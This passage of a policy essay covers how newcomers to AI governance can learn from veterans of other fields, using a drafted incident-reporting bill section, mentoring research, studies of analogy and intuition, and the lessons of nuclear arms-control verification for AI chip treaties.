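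The mentor circles "promptly," "significant" and "appropriate," because a company's lawyer could use any of them to justify not reporting an incident. He suggests that "incident" should mean a malfunction, as it did for the chemical plants he used to deal with. The fellow disagrees, since a model can help someone do serious harm while working exactly as its developer intended. They choose three of the nine kinds of incident listed in her paper.

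Next he asks who will object. The emergency office will probably say that it has no staff for this, and companies will worry about lawsuits and leaks. The attorney general will oppose anything that makes companies harder to sue. His last question is how anybody would find out that a company had failed to report, which the paper did not discuss. The fellow writes this memo:

> To the staff director, Senate Technology Committee, for the committee vote on 14 May: We recommend that the committee add the attached section to the bill. It requires AI developers to tell the Office of Emergency Management about three kinds of serious incident within 72 hours. Without it, the state may first hear of an incident from the press. The Office will worry about its workload, so we kept the list to three kinds of incident. Companies will worry about lawsuits and leaks. Under this section, a report is not an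 admission of fault and the Office keeps the details confidential, but the attorney general can still sue. We advise against waiting for a federal rule, because this is the last AI bill on the committee's calendar this session.

The attached section reads:

> A developer shall report an incident to the Office within 72 hours after an employee responsible for safety or security has reason to believe it occurred. "Incident" means (1) a death or serious injury to which a covered model contributed; (2) the theft of a covered model's weights; or (3) a covered model's use of a computer system without the owner's permission. A developer shall keep its records of each suspected incident for five years and give them to the Office within ten days of a written request. The Office shall keep reports confidential and publish the number of reports it receives each year. A report is not an admission of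 fault. A developer that fails to report is liable for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each day of delay.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In (a), the clock starts when a responsible employee has reason to suspect something, so a company can't gain time by keeping the news from its lawyers. The Office can check the records in (c). The meaning of "contributed" in (b) is still open to argument. The mentor tells the fellow to leave the word as it is, because the committee's lawyers will rewrite the section anyway and she will do better to be available when they do.

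Most of his comments would have been the same for a bill on chemical spills, and the one that drew on his old subject was wrong. The memo also left out the paper's warning that the evidence on whether incident reports prevent later accidents is mixed. The staff director might have wanted to know that, and one more sentence would have fit on the page, though many officials would call the omission good editing.

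### How the nuclear field passes on its craft

Since 2003, the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) has run the Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp, a summer program in San Diego. For the 2026 session, IGCC (2026) chose 32 people from nearly 150 applicants, and it aims for an even split between those with technical training and those trained in policy or social science. Linton Brooks has designed the curriculum and found the speakers since 2008. He negotiated the START treaty with the Soviet Union and later ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads.

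IGCC's *PPNT Agenda* (2025) lists 34 lectures over nine teaching days. They cover the physics and effects of nuclear weapons, deterrence, arms control, international safeguards, law and ethics, the forces of the main nuclear states, missile defense, terrorism and forensics. Brooks gave five of the lectures, one jointly. Other speakers had more hands-on experience, such as Risa Haddal, who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency for five years and lectured on how it monitors nuclear fuel. The last lecture, by Andrew Reddie of Berkeley, was the only one with AI in its title.

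No session title mentions memo writing, drafting or negotiation. The titles may understate how much participants hear about these skills, since a lecture on arms control from someone who negotiated a treaty surely includes a good deal about negotiating. Brooks also opened the course with "A Practitioner's Approach to Nuclear Policy," and the schedule had five small-group dinners. On the last day, participants spent 90 minutes on a policy simulation and then had two and a half hours to present their solutions.

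Judging by the schedule, an older field with many experienced people still spends most of its classroom time on the subject and leaves policy skills to a closing exercise and conversation. IGCC considers the conversation important and reports that speakers often stay for meals, which gives participants many short contacts with senior people.

The program's more than 550 alumni include Kim Budil, who directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Heather Williams, who runs a nuclear policy project in Washington and has returned to lecture. But the program accepts only about one applicant in five, so it would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing.

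### Research on mentoring in other workplaces

No published study appears to measure what mentoring does for people in AI governance, so the evidence has to come from mentoring research in other fields. Much of that research uses a distinction that the management scholar Kathy Kram drew in the 1980s. Career support helps a newcomer get ahead through a mentor who coaches her, finds her demanding work and puts her name forward. Personal support, which researchers call "psychosocial," gives her confidence through encouragement, friendship and example. Horizon's mentors mainly give career support.

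Two reviews pooled earlier studies comparing people with and without mentors. *Career Benefits Associated With Mentoring for Proteges* (Allen, Eby and colleagues, 2004) found that results generally favored mentoring, but that its effects on objective outcomes such as pay and promotion were small. *Does Mentoring Matter?* (Eby, Allen and colleagues, 2008) covered mentoring of young people, students and employees. It also found favorable but mostly small effects, which were larger for students and employees than for young people.

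Lillian Eby, the psychologist who led the 2008 review, later summarized its figures in a set of slides, *The Scientific Evidence Base for Mentoring*. She reports 116 samples with 45,705 people in total and describes the overall impact as "modest at best." She presents these results alongside a 2013 review of 173 samples, which covered only people who had mentors and examined whether more support or a better relationship went with better outcomes. On the scale she uses, .10 is a small effect, .30 is medium and .50 is large.

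| Outcome | Effect of having had a mentor (2008) | Effect of better mentoring (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, such as satisfaction | .16 to .19 | .23 to .41 |
| Behavior, such as performance and skills learned | .07 to .20 | .10 to .26 |
| Motivation | .11 to .14 | .06 to .33 |
| Career success | .05 to .11 | .00 to .32 |
| Health and stress | .04 to .08 | .06 to .18 |

These figures are correlations. Even at .11, the top of the 2008 range for career success, having had a mentor accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people. Eby found no link between having had a mentor and either task performance or staying in a job, although people with mentors more often intended to stay.

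The higher figures for better mentoring look encouraging but may be biased, because mentees rated their own mentors and someone who enjoys her job may rate her mentor kindly. Reliance on self-reports is a common weakness in mentoring research. SIOP's *Example Alternative Session Type Multi Paper* (2024), a sample conference proposal from a society of organizational psychologists, cites a review which found that up to 91% of this research relied on self-reports collected at a single point in time.

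Programs that assign mentors also have reason to expect modest results, because formal mentoring generally does better than no mentoring but worse than relationships that form on their own, as Allen, Lentz and Eby note. Mentors can also do harm. Eby writes that people commonly complain of mentors who lack expertise, neglect them or are a poor match, and that even infrequent bad experiences strongly predict that people will leave. A veteran who pretends to understand AI could therefore be worse than no mentor.

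The comparisons also have a selection problem, because able people attract mentors. *Protégé Selection by Mentors* (Allen, Poteet and Russell, 2000) surveyed 282 mentors and found that they were more likely to choose someone for ability and potential than for need of help. If people with mentors later earn more, some of them would have earned more anyway. The same problem applies to AI governance programs in which mentors choose among applicants who have already passed several rounds of selection.

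An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning mentors at random. *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* reports a 2019 experiment with 591 new sales agents at a US call-center company. In some training classes, the researchers assigned mentors at random without asking who wanted one. In the others, they assigned mentors at random among the agents who had said they wanted one. The company asked each pair to meet for 30 minutes a week for four weeks.

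When the program was compulsory, agents with mentors brought in 19% more revenue a day over their first two months than agents without. About 45% of the gains lasted through the first six months. When it was optional, volunteers with mentors were no more productive than volunteers without. The 17% who declined sold much less than volunteers without a mentor, and people like them gained most from the compulsory program. The researchers attributed about a third of the difference between the two versions to who volunteered and who benefited, and thought that people may also have taken the optional program less seriously.

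AI governance fellows are all volunteers, and most are strong candidates. If they resemble the call-center volunteers, their mentors may add less than the fellows' later careers suggest. However, the new sales agents had to learn things a colleague can explain quickly, such as how to run a credit check, and their mentors did the same job. A veteran who mentors an AI governance fellow has done a similar job on a different subject, a combination none of these studies tested.

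Programs could produce better evidence themselves. A program with more good applicants than places could fill its last few places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers two years later. With a few dozen fellows a year, it would need several cohorts to tell a real difference from chance.

### How craft depends on time, place and field

Some policy skills, such as writing clearly, work almost equally well in any field. Others go out of date, or work in one capital but fail in another.

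Contacts are one part of policy craft that becomes less useful with time. Brooks held his top government post from July 2002 to January 2007, according to IGCC's *2026 PPNT Program Speakers* (2026), and many of the people he worked with then must have retired. But a 30-year-old aide from 2007 is now about 49 and may be running an office, so a few old contacts become more useful. IGCC also invites current officials, who in 2025 included a nuclear policy adviser at the Pentagon and the head of defense policy at the US mission to NATO.

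Procedures change too. Zach Graves of FAI told Transformer that Congress is less centered on committees than it was in the 1990s, so a veteran who learned how it worked then might send a newcomer to the wrong office. A change of administration can also upset arrangements that seemed settled. In 2026 the support that the NNSA had already awarded to the San Diego program was no longer available, even though Brooks had once run the agency. Longview Philanthropy, a private funder, stepped in. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

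Some policy skills do not transfer between countries. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that Congress writes laws itself, whereas civil servants do more of the policy development in parliamentary systems. A mentor with Washington experience might first advise finding a legislator to sponsor the proposal. In London, the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a newcomer would usually do better to persuade the officials who advise the minister. In Brussels, the European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws and members of the European Parliament mainly amend them, so a newcomer who looks for a sponsor there may miss the Commission's drafting period.

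Even New Zealand's framework, which its admirers consider highly transferable, has local content. In its *Development Pathways Tool*, the department that supports the prime minister (DPMC) expects staff to apply the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between Māori and the British Crown, and to engage early and respectfully with Māori. A policy analyst from Ottawa would recognize the general skill of consulting people affected by a policy but would have to learn most of the rest. The tool also assigns 70% of learning to the job itself, which suggests that a mentor can teach only so much by explaining.

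*Recovering the Craft of Public Administration* defends traditional skills such as counseling, diplomacy and political judgment, with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in mind. But it concludes that which skills are suitable depends on the context. That seems right, and the context includes the policy subject. An official who spent years anticipating the Pentagon's objections may never have had to anticipate those of Meta, which spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer.

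British officials have long argued about whether policy skills carry over between subjects, because their civil service traditionally moved people from one to another. Susan Acland-Hood, one of the heads of its policy profession, told Civil Service World that she disliked the kind of generalism that turns into "gifted amateurism" and lets people feel they needn't properly understand the world they work in. A veteran of another field who mentors in AI governance runs the same risk.

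## How to tell when experience from one field applies to another

The chemical-safety mentor in the invented example based his definition of an "incident" on the plants he used to deal with, so the fellow could see where AI differed. If he had only said that her definition seemed too broad, she would have had nothing to check and might well have taken his word for it.

An analogy is an explicit claim that a lesson from one case holds in another because the two are alike in the relevant respects. An instinct is a quick judgment that comes from long practice, often made without stating reasons. Most veterans of a field give newcomers a mixture of both.

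An analogy fails if the two cases differ in something the lesson depends on. It also fails if the lesson was wrong about the original case, which people check less often. An instinct fails if the person developed it on a different sort of problem, or if the world has changed since. A bad instinct is hard to catch because it feels the same as a good one to the person who has it.

A veteran may be unable to justify an instinct when asked. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers worked out which signs they were responding to by asking them about specific incidents. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the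 opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with twenty years on an adult ward would probably have misread those infants.

A newcomer should ask a veteran for the cases behind an instinct. "When did you last see an agency do that?" is easier to answer than "Why do you think so?" It also helps to ask when things went the other way, because people probably remember the occasions that proved them right better than the others. A veteran who can't recall a case may still be right, but the newcomer can't judge whether the instinct applies to AI.

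### When an instinct deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw trouble. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but figures from the training school later showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

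After several years of discussion, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that signs a person could learn to recognize reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker meets the first condition because good bets pay off over time, even though any one of them can lose.

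Feedback can also teach the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

Suppose a former Commerce Department official makes two predictions to a fellow. She expects the State Department to object to a draft export rule because nobody has consulted the allies. She also expects that AI systems will still need close human supervision in two years.

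Her prediction about the State Department meets both conditions fairly well. The department's legal duties, staff and usual complaints change slowly. If she handled five drafts a year for twenty years, she has seen about a hundred responses, most of them in writing and within weeks. Her feedback was less clear than a fire commander's, since an agency may give a polite reason and hold back the real one. A change of administration could also make some of her experience outdated. Still, a newcomer should take the prediction seriously.

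Her prediction about AI meets neither condition. She can't have made many two-year forecasts about AI and seen how they turned out. Kahneman and Klein point to Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasting, in which highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events far ahead. AI may be somewhat more predictable than politics, because people measure what the systems can do and publish the results. But her long experience of export rules gives her no advantage in interpreting those measurements.

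Simple statistical rules may do better than anyone's intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared such rules with human judgment. The rules did better in 63, human judges did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Rules have an advantage when signs are weak because they weigh those signs consistently. So the fellow could start from a published trend in AI capabilities and ask the official why the next two years should depart from it. The trend may also mislead, since such a rule works only while conditions stay roughly the same.

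Much of this applies to AI researchers too. A researcher gets quick feedback on what today's models can do but very little on what models will do in two years. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when a professional has real skill in some tasks but little in others that look closely related, and they consider it normal. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

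Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment on a task is reliable. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it. An earlier review that they discuss found that experienced intelligence analysts and personnel selectors performed poorly. This is a concern for AI governance organizations, which recruit advisers from intelligence agencies and often let mentors choose their own fellows.

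Kahneman and Klein did not study how officials predict one another's objections, so the comparison between the official's two predictions rests on argument rather than their research. They also admit that it can be hard to tell how regular an environment is. Tetlock, for example, needed about fifteen years to establish that long-term political forecasting was close to hopeless.

### Thinking of the right case

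A veteran may know a case that would help with an AI problem but not think of it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumor will also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

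Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sends his army in small groups down different roads to arrive together. Other students read about a general who also sends small groups down many roads, but to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. The solutions are much the same, but the parade problem is less like the doctor's problem.

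The table shows how many students in three of the experiments found the solution with several weak rays, counting partial answers.

| What the students had read | Hint that a story might help | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Parade story | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story and two unrelated stories, memorized | Yes | 92% of 12 |
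| The same three stories, memorized | No | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story alone, memorized | Only after a first attempt | 43% of 37, rising to 76% after the hint |

The hint in the memorized-stories experiment didn't identify the useful story or explain how to use it. Students with and without the hint remembered the fortress story about equally well. Only 3 of the 15 students without a hint found the solution, 2 of them only partially, and those 2 reported that they hadn't considered using the stories. Most of the students without a hint knew a story that could have helped them but didn't see that it was relevant.

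The hint effect seems solid, and Bauernschmidt found it again in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Summarizing earlier work, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people have the most trouble connecting two problems when the problems come from different fields and look different on the surface. AI policy problems often look unfamiliar to veterans because people describe them in technical vocabulary. A newcomer can supply the hint by describing the problem in plain words. "Did you ever have to regulate a company that knew far more than you did?" is more likely to remind a retired official of something useful than a question about model evaluations.

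It also helps to compare several cases. Needham and Begg (1991) report that in Catrambone and Holyoak's study, people who read three similar stories did better on a new problem than people who read one, but only if they made specific comparisons among the stories. So a fellow who asks a mentor for three cases should also ask what they have in common. Needham and Begg also describe an experiment in which people who had read two stories failed to use them when a different experimenter handed out the problem in a different ink and typeface. Moving from treaties to software is a bigger change, so it could also keep people from applying what they know.

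Gick and Holyoak found that students who read the fortress story and got the hint offered fewer other ideas, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for students who read no story. Only 2% of the story group suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of the no-story group. A mentor who describes a vivid precedent in the first week could narrow a fellow's thinking in the same way. The fellow can guard against this by writing down her own options before she asks her mentor.

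Some analogies led students to bad answers. In another experiment, students first came up with their own ways for the general to take the fortress, and many proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another. Of the 24 who did, 10 later suggested spreading the doctor's rays out over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumor. Of the other 21, 3 suggested it. Gick and Holyoak had told students to write down every idea, including ones they rejected, so some of the 10 may have known it wouldn't work.

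The psychologists wrote the fortress story to fit the puzzle they gave students. Real past cases weren't designed to fit AI, so the experiments are better evidence of how people overlook useful analogies than of whether a particular analogy is sound.

### American decisions on Vietnam

Political scientists have studied what happens when officials choose an analogy badly. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use analogies to understand a situation as well as to justify what they do about it. The book examines the American decisions to bomb North Vietnam in February 1965 and to send ground troops that July. Officials drew mainly on three earlier events. Two were arguments for fighting. At Munich in 1938, Britain's prime minister gave in to Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. In Korea, the United States had fought from 1950 to 1953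 to defend the South. The third event was a warning against fighting and came from Vietnam itself, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

*Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) explains how a historical comparison can settle a question before anyone has examined it. The comparison supplies answers about how much is at stake, whether it is right to act, what to do and how likely that is to work. While President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to intervene in Vietnam on a large scale, he wrote to himself, "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson did not listen.

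*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (American Diplomacy, 2011) argues that major Communist powers directed the war in Korea, while the war in Vietnam had local roots. On this account, officials understood Korea correctly but were wrong to apply its lesson to Vietnam. The lesson of Munich was doubtful even for 1938, because it assumes that a firm stand would have stopped Hitler and prevented the Second World War. Khong points out that nobody can prove this.

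Khong concludes that historical analogies have generally misled policymakers, who would do better to rely on the facts, clear strategic principles and international law. This seems too strong, because strategic principles also come from past cases, and a principle is harder to check when those cases are left out. Khong himself is more selective in the same article. He welcomes two American officials' rejection of the Cold War as a model for relations with China, and he does not object to their plan to borrow particular Cold War measures, such as military hotlines.

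Borrowing a specific measure from another field seems safer than adopting a broad comparison with it. The historian Francis Gavin makes a similar point in notes to the podcast Historically Thinking, arguing that calling a situation a "new Cold War" brings expectations that may not fit, including decades of rivalry and fixed blocs. A newcomer could accept a veteran's advice on how to run a hotline and still doubt any broad comparison between AI and the veteran's field.

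The main objection to Khong is that officials may decide first and then look for a precedent. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* argues that people who use historical analogies typically already have a conclusion they want to reach. Johnson's note is some evidence against this, since he wrote it for himself, but people also rationalize in private. If the objection is right, correcting a veteran's analogy won't change his advice, because he will find another. A newcomer can test this by asking what he would recommend if the comparison were wrong. If he would recommend the same thing, the analogy isn't his real reason, and the newcomer should ask what is.

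Khong's evidence also comes from a war that went badly. Scholars have more reason to investigate the analogies behind a disaster than those behind an ordinary success, so case studies like this one can't show how often analogies help.

### Listing likenesses and differences

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, gives officials a simple procedure for handling analogies. Both men taught at Harvard, and Neustadt had advised presidents Truman, Kennedy and Johnson, according to Small Wars Journal. Officials first list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone proposes a precedent, they write down how it resembles the present and how it differs before they discuss what to do.

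For Korea and Vietnam, the similarities would include a divided country, a Communist government in the north, an American-backed government in the south, and a fear that allies would lose faith in the United States if it held back. The differences would include who had started the war and why people in the south were fighting. An official who wrote these down in 1965 would at least have had to consider whether American troops could win a war with local roots.

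Neustadt and May also discuss the swine flu scare of 1976, when officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country, but no pandemic came. According to Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary*, the focus on 1918 led officials to neglect crucial differences. Neustadt and May admired a question from Russell Alexander, one of the government's medical advisers, who asked what new evidence would make the advisers change their recommendation.

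The political scientist Alexander George agreed with Neustadt and May's warning against relying on a single analogy, but objected in *Knowledge for Statecraft* (1999) that they did not explain how to draw lessons from many cases. His own method was to systematically compare many cases of the same problem, such as deterrence, to identify the conditions under which a strategy tends to work and those under which it doesn't. He thought this was more useful to policymakers than a broad claim about how often the strategy works.

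George developed his method over thirty years, but a fellow can do a small version in ten weeks by asking a mentor the same four or five questions about each of three cases. George accepted that knowledge from past cases can't replace judgment about the situation at hand. The method also works best where there are many past cases, and AI governance has few of its own.

A list of similarities and differences also doesn't rank them by importance. The Korean and Vietnam wars had many similarities, but one or two of the differences mattered more than all of them. Whoever draws up the list also needs to know both cases well. A veteran of another field can fill in the column about the past, but someone new to AI probably can't fill in the column about AI without help.

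### A test in five steps

A fellow can turn these ideas into a short test for any lesson that a mentor from another field offers:

1. Name the lesson in one sentence, specific enough that it could be false.
2. Name the features that made it true in the old field. Ask the mentor for two or three cases, including one in which the lesson failed.
3. Check whether each feature is present in AI today, and write down the date.
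4. Say what would change the answer.
5. Ask someone who knows the technology whether the answers in step 3 are right.

Suppose the chemical-safety mentor also tells his fellow that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be easy to enforce, because a company can't hide a serious accident for long. She asks how people used to find out about accidents. He remembers that neighbors smelled the leak or saw smoke, injured workers went to hospital, and the state knew where every plant was. In the one successful cover-up he can recall, the chemical had no smell and the plant was miles from anyone.

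She then checks these features against the three kinds of incident in the bill. If a model contributes to a death, the family and hospital know about the death but may not know a model was involved. If a model gets into someone's computer system without permission, the owner may notice the break-in but not trace it to the developer. If someone steals a model's weights, the thief copies a file and leaves the original in place, so people outside the company may not notice. The lesson therefore applies partly to deaths and break-ins, but not to theft.

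The answer would change if outside auditors could read the company's security records, or if the law protected employees who reported a theft. To think of such conditions, the fellow could borrow Klein's premortem exercise, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why.

Finally, she asks a security engineer whether a company would always know that someone had copied its weights. The engineer doubts it. Under the bill, the 72 hours start when a responsible employee has reason to believe an incident occurred, so a company that never checks for theft may never have to report one. The section needs to require companies to monitor for theft. The mentor's lesson was partly wrong, but the fellow would probably not have found this gap without it.

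Nobody appears to have measured whether the test improves a newcomer's judgment, and someone who names the wrong features in step 2 will get a wrong answer and be more confident than before. The test also takes several hours and an engineer's help, so it is worth doing only for lessons that a paper or a decision depends on.

### The opposite mistake

Newcomers can also go wrong by treating everything about AI as new. When Gick and Holyoak gave students a problem similar to one in a story they had just memorized, most failed to use the story without a hint. Most newcomers to AI governance know few precedents, so they are probably more likely to miss a good one than to rely too much on a bad one. Calling AI unprecedented is also convenient, because it gives people an excuse not to learn what happened before.

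Kahneman and Klein describe a similar error among clinicians, who tended to neglect an outcome's general frequency when discussing an individual patient. A fellow may believe a bill will pass because AI is urgent, and give little thought to how few bills become law. A former committee aide will start from the general rate and ask what makes this bill an exception. This approach is likely to serve the fellow better, even if the aide knows nothing about AI.

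Klein regards the ability to recognize an unusual situation as a mark of expertise. A newcomer who has never seen an ordinary rulemaking is therefore badly placed to judge whether an AI rulemaking is unusual. A veteran knows what is usual in government but may not know what is usual in AI.

The same test applies to claims that AI is different. Anyone who makes such a claim should name the new feature and the old lesson it undermines. For example, a thief can copy a model's weights without removing them, which undermines the lesson that companies can't hide serious accidents. But this doesn't affect whether the emergency office will complain about its workload.

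## Arms control: what its veterans teach well and where they mislead

Arms control is the practice of limiting weapons by agreement, usually between states that distrust one another. Its veterans have drafted treaties, inspected missile bases and judged whether a rival government was cheating. People who think about AI treaties often borrow from arms control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

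### Counting, capping and inspecting

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, meaning those ready for launch, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, largely because bombers aren't normally loaded in peacetime, so inspectors would have found no warheads to count.

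Each government told the other where its missiles, launchers and bombers were, reported when they moved, and could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like.

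The host couldn't know which missile the inspectors would pick, so even a few visits were very useful. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, a single check would have had a 10% chance of exposing the violation, and ten checks in a year about a 65% chance.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major verification failures under New START or two similar earlier treaties. Baker, now a mentor at IAPS, reports that inspectors relied mainly on simple methods such as counting and measuring. The few known attempts at serious violations were discovered, though this record would not include any cheating that went undetected.

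New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the United States and Russia kept exchanging data and notices until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. For the treaty's last three years, until it expired on 5 February 2026, each side relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and report their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the reports. The original system concentrated on declared sites, and in the early 1990s Iraq came close to building a bomb by using secret ones. Governments then gave the agency wider powers in the states that would accept them. Even so, Baker finds that the IAEA learns of undeclared sites mainly through tips from national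 intelligence agencies. An "IAEA for AI" would probably depend on such tips too.

### Skills that carry over

A limit needs a rule for what counts toward it. The earlier START I treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, subject to inspection. A fellow who proposes a limit on AI training runs must make the same kind of choice. If a company splits a run between two data centers, is that one run or two? If it trains a model and another company continues the training, who has to report the total? A former treaty drafter may not know the technical answers but will know that the other side's lawyers will ask. She could have the fellow write the rule and then spend an hour trying to evade it without breaking it.

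Arms controllers also know that inspections can reveal more than they are meant to. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

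Opponents of the full ban also played up a real way to cheat, which was to set off a bomb inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. Daley expects critics of AI agreements to do the same, presenting every conceivable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify them. A veteran of the test-ban debate would ask how much cheating the agreement can tolerate, how likely the monitors are to catch more than that, and how soon. Someone new to AI governance may not realize that an agreement can be worth having even if a small violation would go unnoticed.

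The conflict between inspection and secrecy could be worse for AI. To check a declared training run, monitors might want to see chip inventories, network traffic and records of what the chips did. These would also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and how a leading company organizes its most valuable work. The warhead covers solved a similar problem because inspectors only needed to count the warheads. Daley wants an equivalent for AI. Monitors would learn little beyond whether the other side complied, and the inspected side could check what information they took away. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state.

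He also thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. As AI tools improve, monitors can infer more from the same records, including things the inspected side wanted to hide. The inspected side may share less in response, which creates more doubt and leads the monitors to demand more access. This argument is still untested, but the 1963 negotiations show part of the pattern.

Timing matters as much as access. The IAEA tries to inspect often enough to notice missing material before anyone could finish turning it into a weapon. Baker gives the usual intervals as one, three or twelve months, with the shortest for plutonium that is nearly ready for a bomb and the longest for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work. Newcomers to AI governance can directly copy the habit of asking "how long would we have?", although the answers will differ.

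Rivals mostly built trust through practice. In 1972, the Soviet Union refused inspections in the first agreements to limit long-range missiles because it feared espionage, so both sides relied on satellites. It later accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, then of long-range ones. Scientists can also develop ways to verify a treaty before diplomats agree on one. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that were later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That system operates even though the treaty has still not entered into force.

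The strongest verification systems that Baker studied all grew out of weaker ones. So a veteran might advise a fellow to drop a plan for a complete AI treaty and propose one thing that two governments could try next year, such as a joint exercise in checking how many chips a data center holds.

### "Control AI as we controlled nuclear weapons"

Arms controllers can teach all of this without claiming that AI resembles nuclear weapons. The broader analogy, that governments could control AI as they controlled nuclear weapons, needs four premises:

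1. The dangerous input is physical and scarce.
2. Few states hold it.
3. Rival states fear the same outcome.
4. The technology moves slowly enough for agreements to keep up.

Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, which sit in large buildings and use a lot of power. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities, but they accept that both require finite physical inputs. AI Frontiers disagrees, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicting that Chinese firms will catch up with the few companies that dominate production. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Uranium and plutonium are also easier for inspectors to detect, because they give off radiation and chips don't.

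A bigger difficulty is that anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, whereas nobody can copy plutonium. If a company publishes the weights, thousands of people may have them by the end of the day, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with further training. Running a model for many users still takes many chips, so controlling chips retains some value after the model spreads, although it can't reverse the spread.

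Baker's reply to these objections deliberately covers only rules on training with large numbers of specialized chips. Governments would declare where the chips are, and mechanisms built into the chips would record enough about their use to show whether a training run broke the rules. Inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips were present and that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of about 230 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, whether the data center held 20,000 chips or 100,000.

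Baker argues that with enough preparation, the main problems would be no worse than ones that nuclear inspectors managed. Governments might dislike revealing where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. By a rough calculation, inspections would cost no more than the IAEA's checks, on which the agency spent about $150 million in 2022. But the preparations are substantial, because engineers would have to develop secure, affordable chip mechanisms that protect private data, and governments would have to set up an initial system, even an incomplete one, that they could strengthen later. So the paper gives good reason to do the research, but it can't show that the mechanisms will work.

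Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Two countries are few enough for negotiations, but companies own most of the chips. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models produced by firms in 2023 and two produced by governments.

Private ownership may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because the IAEA already inspects nuclear plants run by companies. Governments sign the agreement and require the operators by law to keep records and admit inspectors. A former nuclear inspector would know how to write such a requirement, but she might underestimate how easily customers abroad can rent chips over the internet. Because of such rentals, a count of the chips in a country doesn't show who is using them.

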